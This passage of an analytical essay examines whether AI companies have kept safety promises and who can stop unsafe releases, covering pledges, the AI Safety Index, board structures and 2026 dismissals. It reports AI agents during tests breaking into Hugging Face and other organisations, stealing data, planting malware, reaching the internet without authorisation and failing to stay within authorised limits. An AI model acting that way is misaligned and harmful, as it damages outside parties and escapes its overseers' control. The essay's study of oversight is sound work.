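Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for an immediate slowdown. He wrote that a commercial "race to the bottom" makes the risks more acute. He said he had changed his mind because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

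Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Current models can, so he expects an extra year or two to reduce the risk greatly. His plan begins with outside evaluators inside each company, which Anthropic has unilaterally promised to accept. The plan limits the speed of progress only in its later steps, when companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on how fast to advance, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Amodei presents this as a way to gain time without giving up "commercial advantage". In terms of the race model, he is asking for help to leave the Nash equilibrium.

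This is good evidence that people at rival companies feel the same pressure, but weaker evidence that the pressure leaves them no choice, since a company that wants to carry on can always blame its competitors. The leading companies might also profit from a joint slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that the companies are in a race to the bottom but notes that Anthropic is winning it and preparing to sell shares. He doesn't want the industry to police itself. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

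*El càrtel de la prudència?*, a Catalan opinion piece in El Món, argues that companies could adopt common safety tests without much harm to competition, but that agreeing on when to launch their next models could shut out newcomers. Customers might then get better models later or not at all, even if prices didn't rise. The piece agrees with Amodei that the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. It wants governments to change the incentives, for instance through liability and compulsory evaluations. These critics mostly object to who would control the slowdown, and their objections don't show that each company already has enough reason to be careful.

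### Customers, courts and staff

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thinks the companies have enough reason to be safe. He argues that people will not want agents that disregard their instructions, that companies are liable for harm, and that trust and alignment will soon set the best products apart (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). His evidence is that Meta delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking any other company to wait.

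The Muse delay shows that a company can slow down alone. The delay also doesn't seem to have hurt Meta's competitive position much, since *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) reports that its models had reached the frontier by October. But it doesn't show that Meta waited long enough, or that the company would accept a much longer delay to prevent a harm its customers would never notice.

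Customers give a company a strong reason to prevent failures that are common, visible and harmful to the buyer. A business whose AI agent deletes its files will look for another supplier. It has much less reason to leave over a rare danger to strangers, and a criminal customer would prefer a model with weaker safeguards. A company can also lose public trust over harm to people who never bought anything from it, but only if the public learns of the failure and connects it with the right company. If people blame AI in general, the loss of trust is shared between the careless company and its careful rivals.

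Liability gives companies their most direct reason to avoid harming strangers. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, told the companies that they face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a damaging cyberattack, The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reported. He added that they don't need anyone's permission to slow down. His claim about liability is an assertion about what courts would do, and victims would still have to prove which model caused the harm and that the company was responsible. When they can, liability should work well for damage the company can afford. It does little about the $10 trillion accident, because the company would go bankrupt and leave the rest unpaid. Compulsory insurance could extend liability to damage beyond what the company itself can pay.

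Employees can punish a company sooner than courts can, because they don't have to wait for an accident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. After a few did, he says, the other companies almost always became more interested in that practice. His account is plausible while specialists are scarce, though he gives no figures and it makes his own company look good. This pressure works best for practices that applicants can see from outside, and it will weaken if companies come to need fewer researchers. El Món reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of the research and development work on Anthropic's future models, up from less than 1% in February.

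### The president's view

Companies might also behave well to avoid stricter laws, but only if they expect those laws to come, and President Trump has given them reason to doubt it. After Amodei's essay, he called the fears about AI "a hoax" and said the only safeguard the country needs is a "strong and smart" president. Mint's *Trump dismisses concerns over growing AI risks, rejects call to slow development* reported a milder remark, that some guardrails were possible, and noted that members of Congress from both parties were pressing for new rules. The threat of legislation is therefore weak, but companies can't dismiss it.

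Business Today's *'Don't kill the Golden Goose'* quotes posts in which Trump also claims to already have "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. The June order to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 suggests that his administration is willing to use such power. A company can prepare for a published rule by complying with it, but when an official has discretion, the company has as much reason to stay on good terms with the official as to make its models safer.

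His main argument is about China: "Whoever wins AI, wins." If a US slowdown handed the lead to a less careful country, it might make the world no safer. That is a serious objection to American companies slowing down alone, and the employees' letter asked for an international effort for much the same reason. But it is no reason to think the companies are careful enough. If the winner really does take everything, enmity is close to 1, which is where the danger is greatest in the race model.

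If Trump's other claim, that robots "are not going to be taking over the world", were true, the worst accident might be one that a company could pay for, and Zuckerberg's incentives might be enough.

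## Have the companies kept their safety promises?

AI companies have reasons to be careful and reasons to hurry, and their conduct since 2023 gives some idea of which have been stronger. A company can fall short of a safety promise in several ways. If it breaks a promise that still stands, outsiders have reason to doubt its other promises. If it rewrites the promise first, it may be honest, but people who relied on the old wording lose the protection they thought they had. If it tries hard to keep the promise and fails, outsiders have reason to doubt its competence.

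### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

When OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023, it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem the team was working on, to be used over four years. Ten months later it closed the team. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned that week and complained that the team had been "struggling for compute", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* cites a Fortune report that the team never got the computing power it had been promised.

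OpenAI's handling of its computing pledge looks more like a broken promise than anything else the large American developers have done. OpenAI had presented the pledge as backing for this team, and one of the team's leaders said it was short of computing power. Closing the team also split up the people best placed to notice a shortfall. OpenAI described the closure as "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts". On a generous reading, other teams could still have used the computing power for alignment, and the pledge's four years run until July 2027.

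The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023 is a fixed amount. If the company's computing power later grew eightfold, it would be 2.5% of the total. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI kept the pledge, because only OpenAI knows how much computing power it had in 2023 and how much of it went to alignment. Even staff had trouble keeping track, according to a former employee who told Obsolete, "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it".

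### Promises to governments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing models before release with outside help, sharing information about risks, protecting unreleased models from theft and reporting publicly on what their models could do. Nine more companies joined over the following year.

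Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was 53%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, with an average of 17% and 11 companies scoring zero. These scores measure what companies had disclosed, so a company with excellent security could still get a zero if it disclosed nothing about it.

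The promise to share information is just as hard to check. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to tell one another about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. In February 2026 the forum announced that its members had shared such information but, as the Future of Life Institute notes, it did not say which firms had done so or what kinds of incident they had covered.

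At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more specific promise. Each would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below thresholds it had set itself. Seven of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute grades signed in Seoul. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI had published frameworks by June 2026, though SpaceXAI had only a draft by the deadline. The French company Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai still had not published theirs, more than a year after the deadline. Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, is nevertheless the only leader of the nine companies to have signed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Signing that statement required very little of Z.ai, whereas a framework would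 have given outsiders commitments to hold it to.

Companies have also disputed which models a promise covers. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, although according to Obsolete, OpenAI's Seoul commitments included publishing test results at launch. OpenAI replied that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". That reading is defensible, but it lets the company decide when its promise applies. OpenAI had also released Deep Research, a tool for searching the web, weeks before publishing a safety report in which it called the product a frontier model. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without a report too, on the grounds that the release was experimental, and published one a few weeks later. A late report can still inform researchers, but it doesn't help people decide whether to use the model on the day it comes out.

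DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, did not sign in Seoul. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reports that the system card for its V3.2 model, released in December 2025, mentioned no safety testing before release. DeepSeek may have run tests without publishing the results. The lack of published results matters more than it would for a rival because anyone can download DeepSeek's models, the company cannot withdraw them later, and users can easily remove the safeguards. The Future of Life Institute credits DeepSeek only with signing general safety commitments, which one reviewer called "generic". DeepSeek has therefore broken few specific promises. A ranking based only on broken promises would put it ahead of OpenAI, which has promised far more and published far more about its models.

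### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic promised in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic replaced binding commitments with "recommendations for industry-wide safety" that it does not commit to following alone. It will no longer pause for lack of safeguards unless it has a significant lead over its competitors.

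Amodei explains this position in the second part of his essay. He considers halting AI development infeasible and also undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders can't check that promise, because it depends entirely on what the company's leaders believe.

The change is defensible, since a company that pauses alone does little for the public if a rival carries on. Anthropic also changed its policy in public, which is more honest than keeping the old wording and ignoring it. But a promise to pause protects people mainly when competitors are close behind, because a company with a long lead can wait without being overtaken. Anthropic made the pause depend on having a lead, so the promise no longer applies when it is most needed. The new policy is also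 hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitment, which made no exception for companies facing close competition.

Other developers have made similar changes. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to let it adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do, and dropped a promise to test versions of its models that had extra training in risky fields such as bioengineering. Obsolete reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update overall but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had weakened its own. Meta also does not disclose some of its risk thresholds, so outsiders would struggle to tell when it had crossed one.

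These exceptions reinforce one another. If every company may relax its safeguards when a rival does, the least careful company can set the standard for all of them. There is usually a company with weak safeguards. The institute's reviewers found, for example, that SpaceXAI had no procedure connecting its risk thresholds to its release decisions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

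Companies can also each promise to pause on the condition that the others do. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed a joint pause on roughly those terms, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support one. But according to the Future of Life Institute, their proposals don't specify what would start the pause, what would end it or who would judge.

Promises about military use have changed as well. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans. Anthropic kept some limits. It refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract as a result. When journalists asked Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in a US strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human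 had made the final decision, but conceded that he did not know how the system had been used. A company can be sincere about its limits and still be unable to tell whether a customer respects them.

### How the AI Safety Index grades the companies

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades much of this record on a single scale. The July 2026 edition uses 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and information sharing. The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a 35-question survey. Outside experts then graded the companies, each in the areas they knew best. They used a fixed standard, so every company could in principle earn an A, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator.

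The institute converts the letter grades to numbers on the American scale, where an A is 4, a B is 3 and an F is 0. It averages the experts' grades within each area, then averages the six areas.

| Company | Score | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D | Yes |
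| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C− | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D− | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | F | No |
| SpaceXAI | 0.65 | F | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | No |

Small differences in score mean little. OpenAI is 0.02 points short of a C+, and the institute gives it a C+ in one place in its text. The gap between the top three companies and the bottom three is much more informative.

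"Existential safety" covers plans and research for keeping control of systems that match or exceed human abilities, so it is the area closest to alignment. Anthropic does poorly there, and one reviewer called its plan for reducing the risk "sensible but entirely inadequate". Its overall grade of C+ owes much to a B+ for sharing information and a B for governance, so a reader who saw only the overall grade could wrongly think that the experts found its plans for controlling advanced AI adequate.

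The Index measures only indirectly whether companies keep their promises. It relies mainly on public information, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful. The Index therefore gives little credit for good behavior that isn't public and might give too much to a company that publishes a misleading account. Mistral told AFP that the Index's framework does not suit its way of developing models, which users can download and modify, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. That may explain part of Mistral's low score, but not why it has no published safety framework.

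The institute also campaigns on AI, and one of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed the call to prohibit superintelligence. A reader who opposes that ban can ignore that indicator. Leaving it out probably wouldn't change the ranking much, because there are 36 others.

### The incidents of 2026

The experts graded the companies before the public learned of a series of incidents in which AI models attacked real organisations during tests. According to OpenAI's technical report, its agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face's security team noticed suspicious activity, and the company was the first to make the attack public, on 16 July. OpenAI says that it noticed something too, but it did not establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

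Anthropic then searched its own records and disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests, beginning in April. According to Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, the models stole data in one case and planted malware in another, and nobody detected either at the time. The public learned of the earliest break-in about three months late. Nearly all of that delay arose because Anthropic hadn't noticed the break-in, since it went public within ten days of OpenAI's discovery.

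Anthropic first told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of its tests, not as evidence that the models had misaligned goals. It later walked that letter back, according to a list of complaints about the company that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. A misconfigured test can explain how a model was able to reach a real company, but not why it attacked. The distinction matters because a company can fix a test's configuration in days, whereas a model that is willing to attack strangers needs different training.

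Meta had also disclosed an incident by early August, and Google has since reported one. According to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*, all four companies reported models taking steps that their developers had not foreseen or had forbidden. Some models intruded on outside websites, so far without significant consequences.

The Hugging Face attack was evidently one of several incidents. On 20 September, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited access to the internet during training, which OpenAI made public within five days. The company was also reviewing its models' past activity, and by late October had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

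These incidents are mostly failures of skill, because OpenAI and Anthropic lost control of tests they had promised to run. OpenAI disclosed more than its written commitments required. Earlier in the year, it had told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy of notifying any outside body about serious incidents. OpenAI also published nine reports on malicious uses of its models between February 2024 and February 2026, and Anthropic published three during 2025.

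Freedman and Hadfield, who are campaigning for a system of independent verification, argue that the public knows about the hacking only because the companies chose to reveal it, and that no independent institution would have found it otherwise. Their point holds for Anthropic's three break-ins, but it is too strong for the Hugging Face attack, which the victim detected and announced. Even then, the public might never have learned who was behind the attack without OpenAI's admission.

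A company can disclose only the problems it has noticed. Anthropic's models had been breaking into other organisations for months before the company looked for such cases, which it did because of what had happened at OpenAI. Better monitoring would help more with this kind of failure than a firmer promise to be open.

### Pauses, delays and a shelved release

OpenAI and Anthropic have also given up time and probably money for safety, sometimes without having promised to. In August, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. After the September incident, it paused training of its most capable models, tightened security, blocked internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Straits Times reported that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed before training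 resumed on 1 October.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. This is some of the best evidence in OpenAI's favour, because it gave up a product over a problem its own tests had found. But the sacrifice may not have been large. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so its customers waited perhaps a few weeks longer for a new model.

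Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, in The Straits Times, reports Amodei saying that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay. An unprompted delay is better evidence of caution than a pause after an accident, when a company has to repair its systems anyway and the press is watching. Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment, with more than 100 others to follow, Tahiti Infos reported.

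Anthropic was willing to spend weeks looking for the 18,000 issues, but it had been training some of the world's most capable models on systems that contained them.

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. The aim is to stop AI systems from speeding up their own development faster than people can follow. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days in the same essay, so Anthropic's commitment is less than a quarter of his lower figure. It may lengthen the period later. The company had just sold shares to the public for the first time, and investors do not seem to have punished it for the announcement, since its share price was up about 8% that morning. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it does not support the idea that any voluntary delay would ruin a company's business.

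According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defends Anthropic's broader record by citing its delay of the Mythos model, its refusal to sell to companies based in China and its support for SB 53, a California AI safety law. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices involved sacrifices, but thinks that in several cases Anthropic had to make them for other legitimate reasons.

In February, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, yet by November it was voluntarily delaying a model for safety reasons. The delay counts in favour of its intentions, but it is less useful to someone who has to plan around the company's behaviour, because a firm that slows down voluntarily can also speed up when it chooses. OpenAI's pauses have the same weakness.

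The companies have kept some promises. Anthropic promised in September to accept outside evaluators, and in October it agreed that METR would assess its models and safety practices. It also met a research goal early. In February 2026 it committed to building, by January 2027, an internal method for defeating its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to find weaknesses at least as well as the combined participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as complete on 6 October, after a comparison with bounties that ran from April to September.

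This goal had a clearer date and measure of success than the pledge to pause. Keeping it also required little sacrifice, since it took good engineering but didn't delay a product. Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and declared that it had passed.

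## Who inside a company can stop an unsafe decision?

OpenAI and Anthropic have delayed models when their own leaders wanted to. Stopping a release that the leaders want is harder, because it takes someone who can overrule the chief executive and whom the chief executive can't simply replace. The table shows who has a formal say at three leading developers.

| Company | Person or body | Who appoints them | Power over a release |
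|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership | Recommends |
| OpenAI | Chief executive | Company board | Decides |
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI Foundation's board | Can order a halt |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | Its own board | Appoints and removes the company's directors |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic, from its staff | Approves, alongside the chief executive |
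| Anthropic | Board | The Long-Term Benefit Trust and shareholders | Can replace the chief executive |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees | Chooses some of the directors |
| Google DeepMind | Internal safety councils | Google | Review safeguards; veto unclear |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's board | Alphabet's shareholders | Can replace Alphabet's chief executive |

### OpenAI's advisers and its Foundation

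OpenAI's testers send their results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of staff that judges how dangerous a model is, reviews its safeguards and advises management. In 2025 its chair was Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years, and Obsolete reported that the group's leadership rotates in one-year terms. The group's advice is not binding. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that OpenAI's framework lets management decide without the group. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision.

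The bodies above him took their present form in October 2025, when OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. Under terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release.

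On paper, this is the clearest veto at any of the three companies, but the committee's independence is more doubtful. When the structure took effect, the Foundation directors supervising the company, including Altman, all sat on the company's own board too, except for the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter. The committee also depends on OpenAI's staff to tell it what a model can do.

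### November 2023

The greatest power OpenAI's directors have is to dismiss the chief executive, and they have used it once. In November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that then controlled the company dismissed Altman, saying that it had lost confidence in him. The directors had no duty to increase profits, and nobody had the legal power to overrule them. Yet five days later Altman was chief executive again, and two of the directors who had removed him resigned.

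According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, pressure from staff, venture capitalists and Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, brought Altman back. Many employees held shares in the company, and his dismissal put its value of more than $80 billion at risk. Transformer reported that 95% of staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate Altman. Their threat to leave was credible because Microsoft had offered to hire those who left. The directors could have refused and kept legal control, but the company would have had hardly any staff left.

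The board also gave staff little reason to take its side, because it never publicly explained what Altman had done. Later reporting suggested that he had misled directors, for instance by leading one to believe that fellow director Tasha McCauley wanted Helen Toner off the board. An investigation concluded in March 2024 that his conduct "did not mandate removal", although the Washington Post reported that the investigation had given employees no confidential way to share information. Whether the board was right to dismiss him remains disputed.

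The episode did not publicly involve a dangerous model, so it is an imperfect guide to what would happen if the Safety and Security Committee blocked a release. Staff might accept a delay more readily than the loss of their chief executive, particularly if the committee published its reasons. But a long delay to an important model would upset the same investors and reduce the value of employees' shares.

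### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, spent that week assuring worried investors and clients that nothing similar could happen at his company. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but that legal form doesn't make directors answerable to the public. Anthropic acknowledged this when it explained why it added the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The trust has five trustees, and Anthropic designed it so that they would have no financial interest in the company's performance. They jointly hold one special share, which lets them elect and remove certain directors. The share pays nothing, and they cannot sell it. In the design Anthropic published in 2023, the trustees also elect their own successors. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who comes from global health.

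The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) says that the trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* says that the trust elects only three of them outright, and other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but it needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person, and the founders are likely to control the committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on it.

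If Anthropic's trustees thought a model too dangerous to release and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed, they could ask the board to intervene. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they could not dismiss him themselves, because their power works only through the board. If the directors refused to act, the trustees could replace three of them, but they would still need a fourth vote for the majority required to order a delay or appoint a new chief executive. The nominating committee could stop them from changing the seventh director. Anthropic might well have released the model by the time they had a majority.

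Anthropic's seven founders hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four of them can outvote all the public shareholders combined. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can also overrule the trust. Employees vote on special matters through a separate class of share, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity.

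In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive and staff defeated the board by threatening to leave. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's founders and staff could outvote the trust, which would be more orderly but no safer if the trustees were right about the danger.

The structure protects well against investors who want faster releases, because public shareholders cannot outvote the trust or the founders. It protects much less against the founders' own mistakes. This balance will change once enough founders have left and their special share lapses. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company after that, though he thinks it looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. Its two members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, so it too will rely on others for technical judgement.

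The May 2025 version of Anthropic's safety policy gave a Responsible Scaling Officer the job of approving relevant decisions to train or deploy models. The officer and the chief executive received reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, made a decision and shared it with the board and the trust, but the trust had no vote. The officer could block a decision by withholding approval, but the officer is an employee and would need unusual independence to keep refusing a chief executive who wanted to go ahead.

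### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has no outside trust or foundation. It belongs to Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, has an ordinary corporate board. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half of the shareholders' votes. Internal councils review safety questions, but Stelling and colleagues found neither an executive risk officer nor a management risk committee in the company's framework, under which safeguards "may be updated if deemed necessary". Someone at Google DeepMind who wanted to stop a release would have to persuade Google's executives. Google also has a large business outside AI, so delaying a model would threaten its survival less than it would OpenAI's. That may make its executives easier to persuade, but it doesn't give anyone the power to overrule them.

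### What the frameworks promise about oversight

Working at the nonprofit SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues compared twelve companies' frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. On each criterion, a framework scored 0% for ignoring it, 25% for a partial treatment with few details, 50% for a moderate one and 100% for an exemplary one. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher initially assessed governance, another assessed the other three groups, and two more checked the scores for consistency.

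Anthropic scored highest with 34%. OpenAI scored 33% and Google DeepMind 20%, and the median was 18%. On governance alone, Anthropic scored 49%, OpenAI 35% and Google DeepMind 12%. A company that copied the best governance provision from each of its peers would have scored 75%, so most of the weakness isn't due to a lack of known methods.

The individual scores match the companies' decision-making chains fairly well. OpenAI scored 90% for having an advisory committee but 50% for that committee's ability to challenge management. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored 0% on that criterion. OpenAI and Anthropic each scored 75% for reporting risks to senior management and the board.

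Directors also need a way to verify that those reports are accurate. In other industries, internal auditors do this. They are employees who check whether the company follows its own rules, and they can report to the board without going through the managers they are checking. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, and Anthropic scored 25%.

Commitments to outside review were also weak. No company scored above 25% for letting third parties vet or shape its tests of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic scored 50% and OpenAI 25% for letting outsiders repeat those tests. All twelve companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with what external evaluators write.

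These scores rate what companies write in their documents rather than what they do. Stelling and colleagues give the example of SpaceXAI, which promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. Like the AI Safety Index, the scores leave out good practice that a company keeps private. They also don't reflect whether a process is badly designed, such as an audit by people without the necessary expertise. In October 2023, OpenAI would have deserved credit for a board that could dismiss its chief executive, but when the board did so the next month, he was reinstated within days.

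Two results need particular caution. Anthropic has replaced the version of its policy that the study scored. SaferAI helped G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, write its framework, which came second on governance with 38%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this help and publish their reasoning for every score, so readers can check whether the scoring was generous.

### Employees as a check

Employees often know about a problem before any director does, and in 2023 they forced a board to give way. They can put the same pressure on management, but an employee who objects alone can lose their job, their shares and their career in a small field.

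In 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing employees from ever criticising the company, and those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned that April because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, said he had given up equity so that he could criticise the company. After the terms became public in May, Altman apologised and OpenAI released most former employees from them. Until then, outsiders could not tell whether researchers who left quietly had no complaints or had signed an agreement not to voice them.

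California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who report dangers if their work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not retaliate against these employees, or use contracts to stop them from reporting, if they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law's other rules. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for such reports. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

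The law protects reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with authority to investigate. It doesn't protect conversations with a private evaluator such as METR, and a dispute in October 2026 centred on such conversations.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 8 October, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang publicly disputed OpenAI's decision the week before to dismiss them. All three had worked on safety or alignment. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation. Wang had coined the term "pacing", which employees adopted in their open letter in July.

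In a post reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but didn't specify what he had said or when. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

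Wang's case involved an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and that nobody removed the access after she told the IT department she no longer needed it and asked them to do so. She said she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately. Financial Express also reports that, according to the three researchers, Balesni had coordinated his outside contacts with board members and executives and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. The three also denied being the source of a press report about models whose reasoning is harder to monitor.

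OpenAI replied that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It said that each of the three had broken the rules more than once, that the misconduct went beyond dealings with an outside evaluator, and that their letter did not mention a "significant breach of trust". It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It also agreed with the letter's recommendations that it keep its promise to embed outside assessors, preserve the ability to monitor models and let its researchers talk openly with outside experts.

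OpenAI has not published evidence for its allegations, and METR declined to comment. It is not clear what information the researchers shared, which rule prohibited sharing it, whether other employees had done the same without punishment, or whether the researchers' warnings played any part in the decision. Both sides could be partly right, because the researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked if they had not given those warnings.

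Mowshowitz is inclined to doubt OpenAI because of its record. He recalls that Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, says the company used a pretext to punish him for taking security concerns to the board. Aschenbrenner's account is a reason for suspicion, but it is one side of a disputed story. Mowshowitz's better point is that OpenAI would have expressed support for the letter whether or not it meant it. OpenAI has since taken on outside assessors, including Apollo, so the researchers' fear that it would use the dismissals to abandon that promise has not fully come true.

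SB 53 might partly help the three in court. Korbak's warnings to his managers could count as protected reports if he reasonably believed that the loss of monitoring created a catastrophic danger. His conversations with METR probably would not count, even though OpenAI had assigned him to have them.

The dismissals could discourage other employees even if OpenAI had good grounds for them, because they can't see what the three did wrong and so can't be sure of avoiding it. The researchers asked OpenAI for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They say the company was making up its internal rules as the Hugging Face investigation went along.

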